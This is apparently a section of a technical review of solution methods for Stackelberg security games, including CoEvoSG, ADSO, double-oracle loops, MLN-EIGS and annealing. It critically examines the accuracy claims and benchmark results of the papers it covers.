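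In other games, the follower's list of possible plans stays short. *A Memetic Approach for Sequential Security Games on a Plane* (Karwowski, Mańdziuk and colleagues, 2019) studies patrol boats that protect ferries from a pirate. The ferries follow straight routes on a timetable. The pirate, who is the follower, either picks one ferry and one time step to attack or does not attack, so six ferries and ten steps give only 61 plans.

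The leader's problem is the hard part of this game because a patrol boat can move anywhere within reach at each step, which gives the leader infinitely many plans. Karwowski and colleagues search these plans with a *memetic algorithm*, an evolutionary algorithm that also improves candidates by local search between generations.

For comparison, they also solve a version of the game exactly with DOBSS, which requires restricting the boats to a grid. If the grid spacing is half the distance a boat covers in one step, their formula gives about 10^11 leader plans for two boats and five steps. They reduce this number by treating plans as identical if they protect the same ferries at the same times. But the time needed to find the possible patterns of protection grows exponentially with the number of boats and ferries, so this method can handle only small games.

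Karwowski and colleagues report that the memetic algorithm found an optimal strategy in the vast majority of games with a known equilibrium. Its running time grew roughly linearly with the number of steps, ferries and boats. The comparison is limited because the MILP is exact for a grid, which matches the game on the open sea only if the grid is fine enough. They chose the grid spacing partly to keep the computation fast.

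### Evolving the follower's replies

Żychowski and Mańdziuk designed CoEvoSG to avoid the long lists that slow EASG down. It keeps a second population of 200 follower plans and scores each leader strategy against the best reply in that population. The two populations evolve alternately, 20 generations at a time.

CoEvoSG scores a follower plan by its highest payoff against any of the ten best leader strategies, a number that worked well in tests on 50 games. Averaging over all leader strategies would eliminate plans that are the best reply to one strategy but useless against the others. Taking the highest payoff against any leader strategy would reward almost every plan, since nearly any attack succeeds against a weak leader strategy. If only the best leader strategy counted, all the follower plans would adapt to it, and the leader could then switch to a strategy that none of them can exploit.

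CoEvoSG's follower population contained the true best response in more than 84% of cases. CoEvoSG found an optimal leader strategy in 38 of the 60 Warehouse Games that an exact solver could finish. Its running time hardly changed with the size of the game, while EASG's grew roughly linearly with the size of the building.

CoEvoSG seems to become slightly less accurate in larger games. With 15 rooms, the leader's average payoff was 0.050 with CoEvoSG and 0.051 with EASG. With 40 rooms, it was 0.036 and 0.040. In games with more than 40 rooms, only CoEvoSG finished within 100 hours per game, so there are no other results to compare with its own. Żychowski and Mańdziuk do not state whether they recalculated the final payoffs against every follower plan. If they did not, some of these payoffs may be too high because CoEvoSG missed the follower's best response.

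### One reply for many leader strategies

ADSO (Augmented Decision Space Optimization) searches for leader strategies that use only a few plans. It gives each element of the strategy an on/off switch and a weight that sets the element's probability when the switch is on. In games played on a graph, each element is a single move at a particular time step. A game with 40 nodes and ten steps needs about 600 elements, compared with about 59,000 complete routes (estimated for three neighbours per node).

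Each generation of ADSO has two phases. In the switching phase, it keeps the weights fixed, tries 200 random settings of the switches, and makes the best setting more likely in future. In the weighting phase, it keeps the switches fixed and draws 200 sets of weights from a normal distribution around the current average. It then uses CMA-ES, a standard method, to move the distribution towards the sets that scored best.

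Żychowski and colleagues compared ADSO with other heuristics on three kinds of game: Warehouse Games; *Search Games*, in which the leader has several units and can find traces of the follower; and *FlipIt Games*, in which the two sides compete for control of a computer network. The table shows the number of games in which each method matched the payoff of an exact MILP-based solver.

| Method | How it obtains the follower's reply | Warehouse (of 60) | Search (of 60) | FlipIt (of 30) |
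|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADSO | Tries every plan, with a shortcut in Warehouse Games | 49 | 41 | 21 |
| EASG | Tries every plan | 43 | 26 | 19 |
| O2UCT | Samples a plan, then seeks a leader strategy to which it is the best reply | 39 | 36 | 17 |
| CoEvoSG | Tries the plans in an evolving population | 38 | 17 | 16 |
| CMA-ES alone | Tries every plan | 15 | 12 | 5 |

The last row shows that exact follower responses do not make up for a poor leader search. CMA-ES alone usually produced strategies with more than 30 plans, most with tiny probabilities, while the exact solutions averaged fewer than six.

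Even ADSO's successes were not always repeatable. Żychowski and colleagues ran it 30 times per game. It found an optimal strategy at least once in 111 games, but it did so in all 30 runs for only 84 of them, and in only one run for three games. On average, it fell short of the exact payoff by 0.0018 in Warehouse Games (roughly 3.5% of the payoffs at stake), 0.0087 in Search Games (about 7%) and 0.0107 in FlipIt Games (about 1%).

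### Danskin's shortcut

Finding the follower's reply to all 200 sets of weights takes time. In zero-sum games, ADSO finds only one reply per weighting phase, for the average set of weights, and scores all 200 sets against that reply. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1966 justifies this.

V(x) is the leader's payoff when the follower best responds to x. If the game is zero-sum and the best response y* is unique, then by Danskin's theorem V has the same slope at x as U_L(x, y*) with y* held fixed. The solver can therefore ignore changes in the follower's reply for small changes in x.

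For example, in the rangers' game from the start of the report, areas A, B and C are worth 12, 8 and 4 to the poacher. If the rangers cover them with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the poacher's best response is to raid A. At the nearby strategy (0.51, 0.3, 0.19), A is still the best target, so reusing that response gives the rangers' correct payoff of −5.88. At (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the poacher would switch to B and gain 6.4, so reusing the raid on A gives the rangers a payoff of −4.8 instead of the correct −6.4.

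The shortcut therefore depends on the 200 sets of weights being close together. If they are widely spread, the search will favour strategies that look better against the old reply than they really are.

At the rangers' best strategy, (0.6, 0.4, 0), no spread is small enough to keep the poacher's reply the same, because A and B are equally good for the poacher. If the solver picks A as the reply, every small shift of coverage from B to A appears to help the rangers but actually hurts them, because the poacher switches to B. In the next generation, the solver uses B as the reply and the search moves back.

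The two ADSO papers treat ties between follower responses differently. *Augmented Decision Spaces for Stackelberg Security Games* (Żychowski, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem only for a unique best response. The 2026 version also claims that when there are several best responses, improving the strategy against any one of them will raise the leader's true payoff, as long as the slope is not zero. The rangers' game is a counterexample. At (0.6, 0.4, 0), the slope against a raid on A points towards more coverage of A and less of B, but the strategy is already optimal, so no change can raise the rangers' payoff.

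The shortcut did not noticeably harm the results. Average payoffs with and without it differed by at most 0.001, though payoffs varied slightly more between runs when it was used. The savings in Warehouse Games were modest.

| Nodes | Seconds without shortcut | Seconds with shortcut | Speedup (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 53 | 48 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 255 | 212 | 1.20 |
| 25 | 551 | 409 | 1.35 |
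| 30 | 804 | 706 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 1,354 | 1,128 | 1.20 |

Both papers state that the shortcut reduces the computation per generation by a factor of 200, the population size. But it applies only to the weighting phase. Turning a switch on or off is not a small change, so the switching phase still needs a reply for each of its 200 candidates. The total per generation falls from 400 replies to 201, which could at most halve the running time. If the search runs for the same number of generations either way, the measured saving of about a sixth suggests that finding replies takes only about a third of the total time.

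The shortcut can't help with escape sensing games because the leader chooses an ordering. Swapping two targets is never a small change, and it may invalidate the follower's old plan.

### Strategy generation

The *double oracle* method, also called strategy generation, starts with a few plans for each side and adds others only when they are useful:

1. Solve the small game that contains only the current plans. This gives a mixed strategy for each side.
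2. Ask the follower's oracle for the best reply to the leader's mixed strategy, out of all possible follower plans. Add it if it is new.
3. Ask the leader's oracle for the best reply to the follower's mixed strategy, out of all possible leader plans. Add it if it is new.
4. Repeat until neither oracle can improve on the current plans.

In the rangers' game, suppose the small game starts with "patrol A" and "raid A". The poacher's best reply to a constant patrol of A is to raid B, and the rangers' best reply to that is to patrol B. In the solution to the game with these four plans, the rangers patrol A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, while the poacher raids A with probability 0.4 and B with 0.6. Neither oracle can improve on this, so the loop ends at the true optimum of −4.8 without adding a plan for C.

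In a zero-sum game with exact oracles, the leader's strategy is provably optimal when the algorithm stops. The follower's oracle shows that this strategy guarantees the leader at least −4.8. The leader's oracle shows that no leader strategy can get more than −4.8 against the poacher's mixed strategy, so no strategy can guarantee more.

If one of the oracles is approximate, half of this proof fails. With an approximate leader's oracle, the leader's guaranteed payoff is still correct, but better strategies may exist. For example, if the oracle failed to find "patrol B", the loop would end with the rangers always patrolling A, for a true payoff of −8. With an approximate follower's oracle, the leader's strategy may be worth less than it seems, but the upper limit from the leader's oracle is still valid.

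An approximate leader oracle with a performance guarantee would preserve part of the proof by giving an upper bound on what the leader can achieve. Suppose the leader's payoff is the probability of catching the follower, and the oracle always finds a plan worth at least two thirds of the best possible value. If its best plan catches the follower with probability 0.6, no leader strategy can guarantee more than 0.9.

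### A getaway driver and a shortest path

*MLN-EIGS* (Samanta, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) applies this loop to police cars trying to intercept a fleeing criminal. The police, as leader, commit to a mixture of patrol plans. The criminal learns the probabilities and chooses a route to one of the exits within a time limit.

MLN-EIGS makes one copy of the road map for each time step. A three-minute road connects a junction in one copy to the next junction in the copy for three minutes later, so every route through the copies is consistent with driving times. Let P(n, t) be the total probability of the patrol plans that have a car at junction n at time t. The method estimates the criminal's chance of escape as the product of 1 − P(n, t) over the junctions on the route. Giving each junction a weight of −log(1 − P(n, t)) turns the product into a sum, so the best route under this estimate is a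 shortest path, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds quickly.

Samanta and colleagues call this reply exact, but that is true only if encounters at different junctions are independent. They are dependent because the police draw one plan and follow it throughout. Suppose the police choose between two patrol plans, each with probability 1/2. A northern route crosses plan 1 at three junctions and never crosses plan 2. A southern route crosses each plan once.

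| Route | True chance of escape | Chance according to the product |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| South | 0 | 1/4 |

The algorithm sends the criminal south, where the police are certain to catch him. It gives the police a payoff of 0.75, although they would get only 0.5 if he went north.

An exact search could track which patrol plans the route has already crossed. With 461 junctions, 200 time steps and five patrol plans, there would be at most about three million combinations, which looks manageable, but the number doubles with each additional plan. Samanta and colleagues do not try this approach.

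The leader's oracle searches for a patrol that crosses as many of the known escape routes as possible. Samanta and colleagues prove that even deciding whether one path can cross them all is NP-complete, so they use a greedy rule that repeatedly sends the car to the nearest point on a route not yet crossed. The rule has no performance guarantee, and it weights all known routes equally, regardless of their probabilities in the criminal's mixed strategy. The published procedure builds a patrol for one car at a time, and they do not explain how several cars coordinate.

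### How MLN-EIGS compares with exact oracles

The benchmark, MILP-EIGS, runs the same kind of loop but computes both sides' replies with MILPs. An earlier paper, *Solving a Stackelberg Game on Transportation Networks in a Dynamic Crime Scenario* (Samanta, Kimura and Yokoo, 2024), compares the two on square grids, with ten games per size. The average times below are calculated from its results for individual games.

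| Grid | MILP-EIGS, seconds | MLN-EIGS, seconds | Games with equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 × 4 | 12.3 | 0.6 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 × 5 | 32.6 | 3.7 | 10 of 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 59.0 | 4.0 | 9 of 10 |
| 7 × 7 | 163 | 17.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 8 × 8 | 382 | 32.6 | 10 of 10 |
| 9 × 9 | 611 | 45.6 | 9 of 10 |

Both methods slow down as the grid grows. From the 5 × 5 grid upwards, MLN-EIGS is about 9 to 15 times as fast, with no clear trend. The payoffs match in 68 of the 70 games, but this is a weak test of accuracy because in the benchmark's solutions to all 70, the criminal is certain either to escape or to lose. The tests include no cases between these extremes, where a good mixture of patrols matters most.

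The 2026 study uses one road network, central Kolkata, which has 461 junctions and 1,020 road segments. The benchmark produced a payoff in 12 of the 25 test cases. It took 7.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 for MLN-EIGS. MLN-EIGS matched the benchmark's payoff in seven of those 12 cases and fell short by 0.086 to 0.385 in the other five.

A shortfall of 0.385 is large when the payoff is a probability, although Samanta and colleagues describe these payoffs as close to the benchmark's. The two methods also measure different things, because the benchmark counts each patrol plan at most once while MLN-EIGS multiplies the chances at each junction. In each of two pairs of test cases, the settings and running times are identical but the MLN-EIGS payoffs differ, at 0.615 and 1.000 in one pair and 1.000 and 0.792 in the other.

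In the remaining 13 cases, the benchmark found no route that reaches an exit within the time limit. The police should then win automatically, yet MLN-EIGS gives them payoffs between 0.396 and 0.907. The two programs apparently allow different routes, so these cases are weak evidence about either method.

The benchmark's running times are puzzling too. The benchmark took about ten minutes on a grid of 81 junctions in 2024, but only seven seconds on a map almost six times as large in 2026. Different time limits or computers might explain part of the gap, but the two sets of results can't be combined to show how running time grows with map size.

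Neither study shows the effect of adding police cars. The Kolkata tests always use four, and the 2024 study does not report how many it uses on its grids.

### What the stopping rule proves

The 2026 version of MLN-EIGS stops when neither oracle produces a new plan. Because the leader's oracle is greedy, the search can stop even if a better patrol exists. The greedy rule uses the list of escape routes but not the current probabilities, so it will generally produce the same patrol again until the list changes.

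The follower's half of the proof also has a gap. The small game in step 1 is a linear program, so the leader's payoff in it must be linear in the probabilities of the patrol plans, but the product that the follower's oracle uses is not. If step 1 uses the true probability of capture, the two steps solve different games, and the criminal may have a better route that the oracle never finds.

The 2024 version has a weaker rule, which stops the search once the payoff has been below 0.05 for ten consecutive rounds. But payoffs in that version range from −1 for an escape to 0 for a capture, so they are always below 0.05. Perhaps the rule is meant to apply to the change in payoff. Even then, ten rounds with little change would show only that the search had stalled, which can happen far from the optimum.

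Samanta and colleagues therefore call their result an approximate equilibrium, but they give no bound on the error. Running the exact MILP for the leader's reply once, after the greedy rule yields no more patrols, would improve the method with little extra computation. If the MILP found a better patrol, the loop could continue. A complete proof would still require an exact reply from the follower.

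### Why the loop does not fit escape sensing games

Strategy generation needs a payoff for every leader plan against every follower plan. In an escape sensing game, many pairs are meaningless because the leader's ordering determines which sensing plans are valid.

The earlier game has one sensor, a recharging time of 2, and targets worth 5, 4, 3 and 2. The follower's best plan against the order 5, 4, 3, 2 is to sense the targets worth 5 and 2. Those targets are only two positions apart in the order 3, 5, 4, 2, so the sensor can't sense both. The payoff table would have no entry for that plan against the second order.

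The leader's oracle has the same problem. The leader could usually invalidate a fixed sensing plan by moving two of a sensor's targets next to each other, but this would not protect anything because the follower sees the new order and makes a new plan.

Assigning a payoff to invalid pairs, for example by letting the follower capture nothing, would fill in the table, but the table would still represent the wrong game. The small game in step 1 produces a probability distribution over orderings, and the follower would have to choose a plan before learning which ordering the leader drew. In an escape sensing game, the follower knows the ordering, so the leader gains nothing by randomising.

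A modified loop could work with one ordering at a time. It would collect the follower's best plans and look for the ordering with the highest payoff against all the collected plans that are valid for it. That payoff is an upper bound on the optimum, because the follower may have better plans not yet collected. Computing the follower's exact response to the same ordering then gives a lower bound, and the loop ends when the bounds meet. Finding the best ordering in each round would be a hard integer program, with conditions that apply each plan only to the orderings for which it is valid. MibS has a similar task when it uses a known follower plan to rule out orderings, and it had difficulty with nine targets.

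### Annealing against a delivery network

Donnel, Lunday and Boardman (2026), in *A Stackelberg framework for disrupting coordinated, multi-asset routing*, use a method much closer to SA. The leader chooses a limited number of places in a road network to slow traffic. The follower sees the disruptions and routes several types of vehicle, which must visit each destination in a set order and within a limited time of each other. After a storm, for example, rescue equipment has to arrive before building materials. The follower minimises the total time to serve all the destinations, and the leader maximises it.

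Donnel and colleagues study a game in which, as in an escape sensing game, the players' interests are exactly opposed, the follower sees the leader's actual choice, and finding the reply requires solving a difficult integer program. They give each routing problem to a MILP solver with a 30-minute limit, so a 45-step search can take up to 22.5 hours. In comparison, SA_Relax makes 462 exact solves in under a minute on the 75-target games.

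Because so few solves are available, the search must choose its candidates carefully. It starts from a greedy solution, built by placing one disruption at a time. Ordinary annealing then moves disruptions at random. An enhanced version tries to move the disruption that seems least useful to where it would help most, and keeps a list of recent candidates to avoid solving them again.

The enhanced version did at least as well as ordinary annealing in 91.7% of the tests. It also found the same best solution with each of five random seeds, while ordinary annealing found a different one each time. In tests with a third type of vehicle, it improved on the greedy start by 12% to 21%.

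The inner solves were not always exact. In the basic tests, the average gap between the best routing found and the proven limit was below 0.01%. When Donnel and colleagues added more vehicles of each type, it rose to 73.9%. By the usual definition, a gap of that size means that if the best routing found takes 100 hours in total, the solver has proved only that no routing takes less than about 26.

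The routing may still be optimal, but a poor one would raise the leader's score. In the tests with more vehicles, a higher score may therefore come from a better disruption or from a routing problem the solver did not finish. Donnel and colleagues could partly distinguish these causes by running the solver for several more hours on the greedy solution and on the best few disruptions from the search.
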